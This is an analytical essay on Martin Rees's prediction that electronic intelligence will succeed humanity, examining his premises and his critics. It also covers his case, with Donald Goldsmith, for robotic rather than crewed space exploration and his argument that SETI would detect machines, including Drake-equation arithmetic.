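# Martin Rees on post-human machine intelligence as humanity's cosmic successor

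## What Rees predicts, and his argument that machines will outlast brains

Martin Rees, born in York in 1942, is a British cosmologist who has spent most of his career at Cambridge. He has studied how galaxies form, the black holes that power quasars, and how the first stars ended the darkness of the early universe. He held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 until 2025, when the UK government named the space physicist Michele Dougherty as his successor (*Astronomer Royal*, 2025). He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010, and he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end humanity or wreck its future.

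Rees thinks humans are near the beginning of the history of intelligence. Since the early 2000s, he has also predicted that post-humans will carry most of that history forward in the very long run. A post-human is a non-human intelligent being that descends from humans or that humans made. It could be genetically modified flesh, part machine (a cyborg) or entirely machine. Rees expects electronic intelligence, which runs on computers or other non-living hardware, to dominate in the end. He also calls it inorganic, in contrast to the organic intelligence of a living brain.

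In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) called the process that would lead there a secular "intelligent design", a play on the creationist doctrine in which the designer is God. He means that intelligent beings will design their own successors by editing genes, adding implants and eventually building minds from scratch, instead of evolving through blind natural selection. He expects the most drastic redesign among settlers on Mars. Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, pointed out that they would be beyond the reach of regulators on Earth. If minds elsewhere took the same path, he concludes, astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) through radio, light or other signs of technology should expect to find machines.

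### How the claim hardened

The early version of this idea left open whether humanity's successors would be biological or mechanical. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) asked whether objects launched from Earth might one day spread life through the galaxy "via genetically engineered life or exotic machines". The article was mainly about the danger that people would destroy that future within a century.

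Five years later the website Edge asked scientists and writers, as its annual question, what they had changed their minds about. Rees (2008), in *We Should Take the 'Posthuman' Era Seriously*, answered that he used to think such speculation irrelevant to practical planning, and no longer did. He had not changed his mind about whether post-humans would come. He argued that fossil fuels burnt over the next fifty years could raise sea levels for a millennium, and that governments already require stores of radioactive waste to stay secure for ten thousand years. If the post-human era is only centuries away, as he thought it might be, the beings who inherit the waste may not be people like us.

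By 2015 Rees had concluded that machines would succeed humans. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) described humans and all their thought as a "transient and primitive precursor" of a machine-dominated culture. A year or two later, in the OpenMind chapter *Interstellar Travel and Post-Humans*, he called it "inevitable that the long-range future lies with machines". He was a little more careful in the 2019 lecture, where he said that space settlers would become near-immortal *if* they made the transition to fully inorganic minds.

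Rees is more confident about the direction of these changes than about their timing. In 2015 he wrote that cautious people, including himself, expected them to take centuries rather than decades. According to notes on a Michigan Tech page, he said in a 2020 talk that there was "maybe one more millennium" before electronic intelligence takes over. In October 2021 he wrote in The Conversation that it might be only one or two more centuries. *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, which he wrote with the astrophysicist Mario Livio for Scientific American in 2023, repeats that figure. His estimate fell from a thousand years to one or two hundred within about a year, so it is a guess rather than the output of a model, and Rees presents it as one, with a "may" or a "maybe" each time.

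### The argument

Rees bases that confidence on four premises, which he gave in nearly the same words in 2015, in the OpenMind chapter and again with Livio.

1. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, and human brains may already be close to those limits.
2. Electronic computers do not have those limits, and quantum computers may have still fewer.
3. Designed evolution is much faster than natural selection. In the 2019 lecture Rees put the difference at centuries against thousands of centuries.
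4. Far more time lies ahead than behind. The Sun formed 4.5 billion years ago and has about 6 billion years of fuel left, and the universe will go on after that, perhaps forever.

From these he concludes that machines will eventually think so much and so deeply that the whole output of human-type brains will look negligible by comparison.

The fourth premise lets him be relaxed about dates. Take 200 years, the upper end of his recent guess, and divide it by the 6 billion years the Sun has left:

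200 ÷ 6,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 30,000,000

That is one part in thirty million. The table repeats the calculation for other guesses and shows how long each would last if the Sun's remaining life were scaled down to one year.

| Time until machines take over | Share of the Sun's remaining life | If that life were one year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years (the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as Rees reports him) | 1 in 120 million | a quarter of a second |
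| 200 years (Rees, 2021 and 2023) | 1 in 30 million | 1 second |
| 1,000 years (Rees, 2020) | 1 in 6 million | 5 seconds |
| 6,000 years | 1 in 1 million | half a minute |

Rees often says that the timescales of technology are "less than a millionth" of the time ahead. Measured against the Sun's remaining life, that would hold even if the transition took nearly six thousand years. In an interview with VICE, he instead used a figure of a billion years in which life could persist on Earth. A two-century transition would take one five-millionth of that time, still less than a millionth. Rees says that people who disagree about AI disagree about the rate of travel and not the direction, and given these timescales, he is also saying that the disagreement hardly matters for his purposes.

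### Do the premises hold?

The premise that human brains are near their limits is plausible but thinly supported. Rees says only that "maybe" we are close to them, and gives no measurement of how close. A brain does have to fit through a birth canal, run on energy from food and shed its heat through a skull. But humans long ago got round the limits of the single brain by writing things down and dividing up the work. The right comparison for a future machine is a civilisation of several billion brains with libraries, which is much harder to surpass than one person. Genetic modification, which Rees himself expects, might also overcome some of the brain's limits.

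His second premise is not true as worded, because computers have physical limits even though they have no metabolism. They need energy, and brains needed far less of it when Rees wrote the OpenMind chapter. He estimated there that the computer that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 drew several hundred kilowatts, while the champion's brain used about 30 watts. At 300 kilowatts, the computer, which could only play Go, would have used ten thousand times as much power as the brain.

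Heat is a related limit. By a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far below what present chips give off per operation, so engineers have a great deal of room left. But the floor is there, and it falls only as the surroundings get colder. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of the room-temperature figure. Rees knows this. In the 2021 article he imagined intelligences that move far away from any star, or hibernate for billions of years until the universe cools, because thinking is easier at low temperatures.

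The speed of light also limits how fast a very large computer could think. Rees told VICE that an advanced civilisation might build computers on the scale of a planet. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the diameter of the Earth, while a fast nerve signal, at around 100 metres a second, crosses a human brain in one or two milliseconds. A planet-sized computer could do vastly more at once than a brain, but any thought that had to draw on all of it would be slower than the same step in a human head.

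Machines still have a much higher ceiling than brains, because an engineer can give a computer more power, more hardware and better cooling, and nobody can do that for a brain. That is enough for Rees's argument, though his phrase "no such limits" suggests more. It also leaves open how much intelligence the extra processing power would produce. In 2021 he went from exponentially rising processing power to AI that "could then get exponentially smarter". That does not follow, since each doubling of processing power might bring a smaller gain in intelligence than the one before. He had been more careful in the OpenMind chapter, where he wrote that processing power would not be enough and that machines would also need good senses and the software to interpret them.

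The third premise, about speed, is the best supported. Natural selection takes many generations to spread a change, while a designer can make one in an afternoon. Rees adds an argument from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that once machines surpass people, they can design even better machines themselves. But neither the speed of change nor the time available determines its direction.

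A long future leaves room for change without showing which change will happen. Six billion years is also enough time for extinction, a long stagnation, a lasting ban on machines of a certain kind, or organic minds that improve until they no longer want what silicon offers. To show that the change is "inevitable", Rees needs a reason why it would go one way and not reverse. He has part of one, since Good's machines would keep pulling ahead, and electronic minds need neither air nor water, so they could live on when the dying Sun has made the inner planets uninhabitable. This is better support than anything about processing power for the claim that machines could *outlast* brains. It still doesn't make the change inevitable, because people would first have to build such machines and let them go. Machine thought could also swamp human thought without humans disappearing. Bacteria vastly outnumber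 people but haven't replaced them, and organic minds could likewise persist as a small minority, despite what the title of the 2015 essay implies.

### The survival assumption

Rees also openly assumes that technological civilisation will last long enough to make the handover. He told VICE he was confident of the changes "if we can survive the next century", and in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) saw no grounds for confidence that humanity can survive the worst that future technologies might bring. He tends to omit this condition when he discusses the cosmic future, and it matters more than the arithmetic suggests.

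Suppose that in each century there is a fixed chance *p* that machine intelligence takes over from humans, and a fixed chance *q* that technological civilisation ends for good before it does. Given enough centuries, one of the two is practically certain to happen. The chance that the machines come first is

p ÷ (p + q)

and the length of the future appears nowhere in it. If *p* and *q* are both 1 percent, the odds are even, and they stay even whether the Sun has six billion years left or sixty billion. Cosmic time makes an outcome close to certain, but it does nothing to choose between the outcomes.

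The dispute over decades or centuries does matter here, because a slower transition means a longer exposure to disaster. The podcast page at CSER, the Cambridge centre, sums up Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century* as giving humans a 50 percent chance of surviving past 2100. If the same odds held for the following century, humanity would have only a one in four chance of surviving to complete a transition that took two centuries. That summary is probably too grim. In the 2014 lecture Rees recalled that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. His argument allows for setbacks, since a civilisation that collapsed and took five thousand years to recover would lose less than a millionth of the time remaining. The argument would fail only if humanity went extinct or never recovered from a collapse.

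### Hanson's objection: inertia

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a future of machine minds, reviewed Rees's 2018 book *On the Future* in *On the Future by Rees*. His general complaint was that Rees covers so many topics that he has time to give an opinion on each but not to argue for it. That criticism is fair when applied to the four premises, which have gained little supporting detail since 2015.

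Hanson objected in particular to a passage that Rees also used in the 2019 lecture. Rees wrote that we feel an affinity with the artists of antiquity across thousands of years, but can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us. Hanson replied that the mere possibility of redesigning minds is far too little to support this. Existing mental and social structures have "huge inertia", because at every step the worthwhile changes are the ones that fit what is already there. A firm that adopts a new kind of worker, human or not, needs one that can deal with its customers, contracts and colleagues. Hanson therefore expected "a lot of resonance".

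Hanson slightly overstates Rees's position. Rees has zero confidence that our successors will resemble us, which is different from predicting that they won't. But Hanson gives a reason to have some confidence, and Rees hasn't explained why he has none. Some of Rees's own material fits Hanson's view. In the OpenMind chapter, Rees notes that computers learn to translate by reading millions of pages of European Union documents, which people wrote. He also notes that computers don't learn the way babies do, so a machine might pick up human habits of expression without whatever lies behind them in a human.

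Over a few centuries, the span Rees named, Hanson seems to have the stronger argument. Over billions of years inertia is a much weaker reply, because a long enough chain of small, compatible changes can end up anywhere. Latin became French without any generation failing to understand its parents. Inertia also concerns what the successors will be like, not what they will run on, so Hanson could be right about resonance while Rees is right that the minds will be electronic.

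### His timescale and the AI of late 2026

When Rees gave his 2014 lecture, robots could not tie a shoelace or recognise and move the pieces on a real chessboard as well as a child. A guess of centuries was cautious but hardly eccentric then, though it looks different now.

On 5 November 2026, AP (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading. To the extent that AI's own help explains the faster pace, this is an early and partial form of the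 loop that Good described and Rees retells, with people still heavily involved.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, however, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. In October the two best models scored 65 percent on average. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, deliberately leaving out work in the physical world.

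Even a pessimist would now expect the remaining gap in computer work to close within years or decades, though the last third of Epoch's marks may be much harder to gain than the first two thirds. Rees's "overtaken or transcended" covers more than computer work. To succeed humans, machines would also need to see and handle the world as well as people do, and eventually to run their own mines, power stations and chip factories. One or two centuries remains a defensible guess for all of that.

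Rees would probably not mind if his predictions proved early or late. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees (2015) called scientists "rotten forecasters". In the 2014 lecture, he had cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as moonshine in the 1930s, and an earlier Astronomer Royal, who called space travel "utter bilge" in the 1950s. Both men expected too little. The cautious forecasters, among whom Rees counted himself in 2015, seem to have made the same mistake, at least about computer work.

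## Robots in place of astronauts, and the settlers who might become post-human

Rees expects most of the post-human future to happen away from Earth, and he gives two accounts of how intelligence would get there. In one, robots explore the solar system for people who stay on Earth. In the other, a few human adventurers settle on Mars and gradually make themselves post-human. He often gives both accounts in the same talk, though they are harder to reconcile than he suggests.

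In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), Rees and the American science writer Donald Goldsmith argue that robots rather than astronauts should explore space beyond low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometres up where the International Space Station flies. Rees went further in a May 2022 radio interview, Science Friday's *The End Of Astronauts*, saying he saw no case for any public body to send people into space, even into Earth orbit. He does not object to people going at their own expense, and says we should cheer them on.

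### The case for robots

The main reason to send robots instead of astronauts is cost. People need air, water, food, living space and shelter from radiation, and they expect to come home. A robot needs almost nothing on the six-month trip to Mars. In *More machine than human?*, a review for Physics Today, Beichman (2023) reports that, overall, the book puts the cost of exploring with people at 50 times that of exploring with machines.

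The best example given is the Hubble Space Telescope, which astronauts visited five times to correct its faulty optics and fit better instruments. According to Physics World's *Human versus machine, in space* (2022), the director of the institute that manages Hubble estimated that those visits cost as much as building and launching seven replacements. By that estimate, each visit cost as much as 1.4 new telescopes on average. But the astronauts flew on the Space Shuttle, which was expensive even for a crewed vehicle. If the visits had cost half as much, repairing Hubble would have been cheaper than replacing it each time.

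Other figures in the book are unreliable. A critic reviewing *The End of Astronauts* in The Space Review found two prices for SpaceX's cargo deliveries to the space station, $1,250 a pound in one chapter and $8,000 in another. In 2018, NASA's auditors had put the price at about $28,700 a pound. The errors hurt the authors' credibility more than their argument, since keeping a crew supplied is even more expensive at the true price.

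In *The Future of Spaceflight*, a speech from May 2024, Rees guessed that a crewed return trip to Mars could cost NASA a trillion dollars. He blamed the agency's caution since the Shuttle disasters for the cost. The Shuttle failed twice in 135 launches, a rate of 1.5 percent, and each failure was a national trauma because NASA had presented the vehicle as safe for civilians. Rees thought it unrealistic to expect even a 98 percent chance of a safe return from Mars.

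Space also harms the body. A solar storm could kill a crew between planets, so their ship would need a shelter. Reason's mostly favourable review, *The End of Astronauts*, mentions cancer from cosmic radiation, bone loss and mental breakdown. Nobody knows what years of partial gravity would do to the body. An article in The Space Review in March 2026 pointed out that only the 12 Apollo moonwalkers have felt it for more than 30 seconds at a time, and none of them for much more than three days.

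Robots are getting better at working without human guidance. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that must wait for instructions gets little done. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, needed constant guidance around rocks and dunes. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, uses six hazard cameras to choose its own path, though in 2022 it still could not pick out interesting rocks by itself. Rees told Science Friday that the kind of AI that reads lung X-rays better than doctors would be able to do the geology in 10 or 20 years.

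### What the authors reject and what they concede

Goldsmith and Rees dismiss most of the traditional reasons for sending people into space. According to Reason, they are unmoved by President Kennedy's line about going to the Moon because it is hard, and by the claim that humans are hard-wired to explore. They ask why there is any hurry if living on several planets is humanity's destiny. Rees would like a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon, shielded from Earth's radio noise, but he thinks robots could assemble it. Goldsmith called it circular to build a Moon base just to prove that people can live in space.

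Rees is most scathing about Mars as a refuge, an idea he associates with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Nowhere else in the solar system is even as mild as Antarctica or the top of Everest. Rees said that coping with climate change is "a doddle compared to terraforming Mars", which would mean remaking its air and climate to suit people.

The authors also worry that astronauts would contaminate Mars and spoil the search for life there. Reason's reviewer considered this one of their weaker arguments. It seems stronger than that, because engineers can sterilise a rover before launch but not a person.

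In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Rees and Goldsmith granted that astronauts inspire young people to go into science. They also recalled that the first geologist on the Moon noticed strange orange soil, probably left by unsuspected volcanic activity. No robot of the time could have done that. In *The case for public funding of astronauts weakens as robots improve* (PoliticsHome, 2024), Rees admitted that today's rovers "may miss startling discoveries that no human geologist could overlook".

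### The reviewers' objections

In 2012 the planetary scientist Ian Crawford compared people and robots on 18 skills used in exploration. People were better at 13, robots were better at four, and they tied on one. Goldsmith and Rees predicted that within 20 to 30 years of that comparison, people would lead only in cognition and decision-making. The Space Review's critic called this prediction "AI triumphalism" and complained that they gave no evidence for it.

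Chris McKay, an astrobiologist who has helped plan Mars missions, expected slower progress than the authors did. He told them in a 2021 interview that robots would have to double their abilities at least five times to match a capable human field assistant, and that each doubling was taking more than a decade. At that rate, five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take until the 2070s. McKay thought innovation in the space business might greatly shorten the wait, but he saw no prospect of a robotic field scientist in the near future.

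AI has advanced much faster than The Space Review's critic expected in 2022, when the slow progress of self-driving cars seemed a good reason for caution. It has advanced most in the reasoning that Goldsmith and Rees left to humans. Deciding from photographs which rock deserves a closer look can mostly be done on a computer, and the best models now come close to experts at much of that work. Digging the rock out is harder to automate. Spacecraft also lag behind laboratories because engineers have to freeze a design several years before launch. Rees noted in 2017 that the New Horizons probe photographed Pluto with 1990s technology. His forecast of 10 or 20 years still looks reasonable for the geology, but optimistic for a field assistant's manual work.

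People are also faster. A Science Friday listener argued that astronauts could do in days much of what all the rovers had done, but that getting them there was a nightmare. Goldsmith and Rees ask how much the public will pay for such advantages. If their cost ratio of 50 to 1 is about right, the fair comparison is between one crew at one site and fifty rovers at fifty sites.

That reply does not answer the argument from national prestige. Beichman, an astronomer who once nearly became an astronaut, accepted that the balance of cost and risk favours robots, but added that "not all the reasons why we explore are rational". He expected politics and human desire to put people on the Moon anyway. Rees argued, in an essay that Inverse republished in 2022, that superpower rivalry can no longer justify spending on the scale of the Cold War. Rees may be right, but rivalry still influences governments.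 The presidential order of December 2025 behind the current American plans for the Moon is titled *Ensuring American Space Superiority*.

The authors have a better case on public interest. Physics World cites polls in which only 10 to 20 percent of Americans were highly interested in space exploration, while 63 percent gave top priority to monitoring the Earth from satellites. Rees says the space station made the news when its toilet broke and an astronaut sang David Bowie songs. Beichman thinks pictures from Mars rovers and the James Webb Space Telescope are more likely to awe children than pictures from the station. But a flight to the Moon attracts much more attention than another trip to low orbit.

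The Space Review's critic preferred to combine robots and astronauts. A committee of the US National Academies had just endorsed Endurance-A, a rover that would drive more than 1,000 kilometres across the Moon's south polar region and deliver 100 kilograms of rock to astronauts, who would bring it home. If people are going anyway, for prestige or profit, they may as well do some science. That is sensible, but it treats the astronauts' trip as already paid for, and Goldsmith and Rees dispute whether it should be.

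### After Artemis II

On 1 April 2026 NASA launched Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon in 54 years. It carried four astronauts round the Moon and further from Earth than anyone had been before. In Physics World, Cooper (2026) described the world as gripped with excitement. In the Guardian that month, Rees and Goldsmith repeated that human spaceflight is costly and dangerous and that machines could do much of the exploring. The Gentle Light's *AI and robotics will aid human space exploration* summarises a reply to them, whose author expected robots to take over repetitive and hazardous work at a lunar base and people to keep the fieldwork that needs creativity and judgement.

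In his 2024 speech, Rees put the cost of Artemis at $90 billion, which is about right. Scott (2024), in *Key Challenges Facing NASA's Artemis Campaign*, testimony to Congress by NASA's acting inspector general, projected $93 billion for the fiscal years 2012 to 2025. Scott estimated that each of the first four launches would cost at least $4.2 billion, on top of $42 billion already spent on development. The cost per launch rises to nearly $15 billion if the development money is spread over those four flights. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, counted from 2017 and put the total at roughly $105 billion by the first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo in 2025 dollars.

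Keeping people alive accounts for only part of this cost. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examined four Artemis systems that NASA now plans to cancel or repurpose. Their contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, partly because of unrealistic schedules, changing requirements and poor work by contractors. Robotic projects can go over budget in the same way, and the Webb telescope cost many times its early estimates.

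NASA now relies more on robots. It plans to land a crew in 2028, but *NASA could send robots and rovers to the moon once a month* (Summerall, 2026) reported that its administrator, Jared Isaacman, wanted almost monthly uncrewed landings from 2027 to start building a Moon base. *« Trop dangereux »* (Lausson, 2026) reported that in August Isaacman wanted to keep moonwalks to a strict minimum and leave most of the construction to machines. He still defends sending people. One reason he gave, in remarks quoted by Good Morning America, was a need to "master the skills for where we will inevitably go next", which is close to the reasoning that Goldsmith called circular.

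Mars has become a lower priority. *The consensus problem* (Dreier, 2026) described how Congress ignored NASA's request for a billion dollars towards a rapid crewed Mars programme. Rees would hardly mind, because he wants private money to pay for sending people to Mars.

### From Mars to deep space

Rees expects billionaires and sponsors to send volunteers on cheap, dangerous flights, some of them one-way. He compares them to the polar explorers Scott, Amundsen and Shackleton, who he says accepted a 50 percent risk of not coming back. By 2100 a few of the volunteers may be living on Mars, under a dome or in a cave.

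Settlers' bodies would be poorly suited to Mars, where gravity is about a third of Earth's and nobody can breathe the air. Rees thinks people will have powerful genetic and cyborg technology by then. People on Earth would have less reason to use it, and he hopes governments would restrict it, but settlers would need it badly and live "far beyond the clutches of the regulators". Within a few centuries, their descendants might be a different species.

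That species might be flesh and blood, part machine or, if people learn to download themselves into computers, wholly electronic. Rees suggests that electronic beings might prefer weightlessness, especially for building very large structures. They would then have little reason to stay on a planet. Distance would also matter less to them, because a nearly immortal machine could switch itself off during a journey too long for any human crew to survive. At the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres a second, reaching the nearest star would take some 75,000 years.

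The weakest step in the argument is the settlers' escape from regulation. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space. Enforcing it on Mars would be difficult, and Physics World quotes the authors' description of space as a lawyer's paradise without courts. But a small base would depend on Earth for medicines, computer chips and laboratory equipment, so a government that controlled the supply ships would have a lot of influence over the settlers. They would escape that influence only once they could make these things themselves. That would probably take thousands of people with many different skills, but Rees expects a handful of thrill-seekers and no mass emigration.

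Life on Mars gives people a reason to want sturdier bones and better resistance to radiation, but no obvious reason to want an electronic mind. The better their new bodies worked, the less they would need one. Rees says only what would follow if they made that change. To explain why they would, he has to go back to his general argument about the limits of brains, which applies just as well on Earth.

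### Why would it start with settlers?

If robots explore better than people, it is odd that the post-human era should begin with human explorers. Rees's dates make it odder.

| Development | When Rees expects it |
|---|---|
| AI closes the gap with human explorers | 2034 to 2044 |
| Robots build huge structures in space | by the second half of this century |
| A few private settlers live on Mars | perhaps by 2100 |
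| Their descendants become a new species | perhaps a few centuries later |

On this timetable, capable machines would be working throughout the solar system for decades before anyone settled on Mars. Rees said in 2017 that construction by robots in space could "run away", with ever bigger machines making ever larger things, perhaps under control from Earth. If those machines became intelligent enough to manage without that control, they would already be post-human in his sense, and would have reached deep space without any settlers.

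Rees could answer that engineers build robots to do a job, while settlers would want to change themselves. That makes the two accounts consistent, but it also makes the settlers less important to his argument. They matter if people are to *become* the successors rather than just build them. His wider prediction, that electronic intelligence will eventually dominate, does not depend on anyone going to Mars.

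Hanson raised a more serious problem in his review, *On the Future by Rees*. Businesses gain from being near their customers, suppliers and skilled workers, which is why cities exist. Hanson therefore expected most economic activity to stay on Earth until the planet fills up and growth here has to slow. Post-human changes might be somewhat more useful in space, but they would also give a large competitive advantage on Earth, and Hanson saw little reason for the rules in the two places to differ much. To him, the Mars story looked like an attempt to reassure readers that such changes needn't bother them if they stayed on Earth.

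In the very long run, Hanson and Rees could both be right. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that kept growing would eventually have to expand into space. But the major changes might already have happened on Earth by then. Rees's account gives some support to this, since his settlers' technology has to come from laboratories on Earth.

Rees told the 2024 audience that he wouldn't expect such rapid changes in humanity on Earth, and "certainly wouldn't wish for" them. Changes to human bodies may indeed stay slow here. Many countries ban the editing of genes that children would inherit, and a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Competition has not led countries to abandon those rules, although Hanson's argument might suggest it would. But companies are already developing machine intelligence on Earth,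 close to the chip factories, power stations and customers they need, and Rees thinks this form of post-human intelligence will win in the end. He partly admits the problem in the same sentence of his speech, adding that human survival will depend on keeping AI "benevolent", a condition he would have little need to state if the powerful machines were all going to be in deep space.

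## Why Rees thinks SETI would find machines

If human descendants could become electronic and move into deep space, intelligent beings elsewhere may have done so already. The Michigan Tech page lists Rees as chair of the advisory group of Breakthrough Listen, the largest SETI programme, which the investor Yuri Milner launched in 2015. He said in BBC Focus' *Lord Martin Rees* that nobody involved would put the chance of success above a few per cent, and that he would put it lower. He claims only that if astronomers do find an intelligence, it will probably be electronic.

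### The timing argument

Life on other planets need not evolve on the same timetable as life on Earth. If it lags well behind, a telescope will find no technology. On a planet whose star formed before the Sun, it might be more than a billion years ahead. Rees guesses that a technological species remains organic for a few thousand years at most, while its electronic successors might last for billions. He concluded in The Conversation, and again with Livio in Scientific American, that we would be very unlikely to detect aliens in the "brief sliver" of time when they were still organic.

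Long head starts over humanity should be common. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites an estimate that about 86 percent of the stars ever born in the Galaxy formed before the Sun. Without assuming anything about machines, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) argued in *Contact Inequality* that the chance of contact with an intelligence rises at least in proportion to its age. If so, the first one we meet will probably be older than ours even if most intelligences die young, provided that the average lifetime could be at least 2.7 times our own age.

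But an alien intelligence older than ours need not be electronic. Rees acknowledges that his conclusion holds "if" alien intelligence evolved along the path he predicts for humans. He is extrapolating from one species, which has not yet made the change to electronic intelligence.

The historian of science Dick (2003) had already tried to fill this gap in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. He argued that we may live in a "postbiological" universe, where most intelligence is artificial. He credited earlier writers with raising the idea, including Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway in 1966. Dick estimated that intelligence could have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. He also proposed an "Intelligence Principle": a society that can improve its intelligence will do so, and endangers itself if it does not. So, he argued, any civilisation that lasts more than a thousand years after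 inventing computers has almost certainly become a machine civilisation. Comparing a thousand years of biology with a billion years of machines, he concluded that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

That figure is only as reliable as the principle behind it, and Dick admitted that nobody has an accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth. But Rees's argument requires a much weaker assumption, as some arithmetic shows.

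### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation to organise a meeting in 1961. It estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at one time:

N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R\* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life appears, then intelligence, then detectable technology. The product of these six terms is the rate at which new civilisations appear. Multiplying that rate by L, the average time a civilisation remains detectable, gives the number detectable at any one time, just as births per year multiplied by life expectancy gives the size of a steady population.

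Rees argues for a larger value of L, the Drake equation's term for how long a civilisation remains detectable. He notes that estimates of it run from 1,000 to 100 million years. He thinks an organic civilisation might last for millennia at most, but its "electronic diaspora" could continue for billions of years. The Galaxy might then hold more civilisations than astronomers thought, most of them artificial.

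The following illustration is not his own. Suppose one new civilisation appears in the Galaxy each century, a rate that Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, derives from optimistic values for the first six terms. Each lasts 10,000 years in organic form. Only one in a hundred gives rise to an electronic civilisation, which then lasts a billion years. If the rate has been steady for long enough, the Galaxy now contains

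- organic civilisations: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100
- electronic civilisations: 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000

In general, if Lo and Le are the organic and electronic lifetimes and *p* is the share of civilisations that make the transition, the organic share is

Lo ÷ (Lo + p × Le) = 10,000 ÷ 10,010,000 ≈ 0.1%

Rees's conclusion about numbers doesn't depend on the rate at which civilisations form, because that rate cancels out. It holds in this example even though 99 in 100 civilisations never produce a lasting machine successor.

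Electronic and organic civilisations may not be equally easy to detect. Let *d* be the chance of detecting an electronic civilisation at a given moment, divided by the chance of detecting an organic one. The organic share of *detections* is then Lo ÷ (Lo + d × p × Le).

| Detectability of an electronic civilisation, relative to an organic one | Organic share of detections |
|---|---|
| the same | 0.1% |
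| a tenth | 1% |
| a thousandth | 50% |
| a hundred-thousandth | 99% |

Rees's prediction about what SETI would find therefore depends on detectability as much as on number, and he says little about it.

### How visible would they be?

Garrett, a radio astronomer at Manchester, gives a reason to think that *d* could be tiny. He replaces L in the Drake equation with a detection window, the time during which a civilisation uses technology that we can pick up. He supposes that the window closes once the technology has improved a million-fold since it first became visible. A million-fold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so

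window ≈ 20 × doubling time

The window is about 2,000 years if technology doubles in capability every century, 500 years if it doubles every 25 years, and 100 years if it doubles every five. For machines that double their abilities every year, it is about 20 years. Human radio has changed in this direction, going from a few powerful broadcasting masts to billions of weak mobile devices within 50 years.

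A window of 20 years in a life of a billion years would make *d* one in fifty million, and almost every detection in the illustration would be organic. Garrett points out that searches would favour the "slow growers". He shares Rees's expectation that advanced civilisations become post-biological, but his model undermines the prediction that we would find one.

The model is too simple, as he acknowledges. A civilisation might leave a beacon running for millennia, or build structures around its star that last for millions of years. Heat is a more general problem for the model, because machines have to get rid of the heat from their computing however they communicate. Machines that use a great deal of energy therefore can't easily become undetectable.

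Electronic civilisations might even be easier to detect than organic ones, because machines that built on a large enough scale could be brighter. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025) concerns civilisations that become very bright for a short time, but the geometry applies to any bright source. Astronomers can see a source 10,000 times as luminous as another from 100 times as far away, and so throughout a million times the volume of space. They would detect both kinds equally often even if the brighter kind were a million times rarer.

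### A simulation of the Drake equation

Most of the terms in the Drake equation are unknown, so De Visscher (2020), an engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, replaced them with probability distributions in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*. He ran two linked versions of the equation, one for biological and one for artificial civilisations, and drew each term at random at least 100,000 times. He treated the creation of a spacefaring AI as an additional step, as difficult as developing interstellar communication. He counted how often the Milky Way came out as biological, artificial or empty.

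| Median lifetime, biological / artificial (years) | Biological | Artificial | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1 million | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 1 million / 1 million | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| 1,000 / 100 million | 3% | 75% | 22% |

Artificial intelligence comes out ahead in every row, largely because of how he scored the runs. He labelled the Galaxy artificial whenever a run produced more than one artificial civilisation, however many biological ones it also produced. In the second row, biological civilisations are about 100 times as numerous as artificial ones, yet the Galaxy counts as artificial in almost half the runs. In the first row, the median numbers are close, at 0.5 biological and 0.7 artificial.

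De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that AI would spread so fast that it would be everywhere. If he is right, his results support Rees's view of who dominates the Galaxy. But De Visscher assumes that AI would expand, which Rees is reluctant to do.

### What a detection might look like

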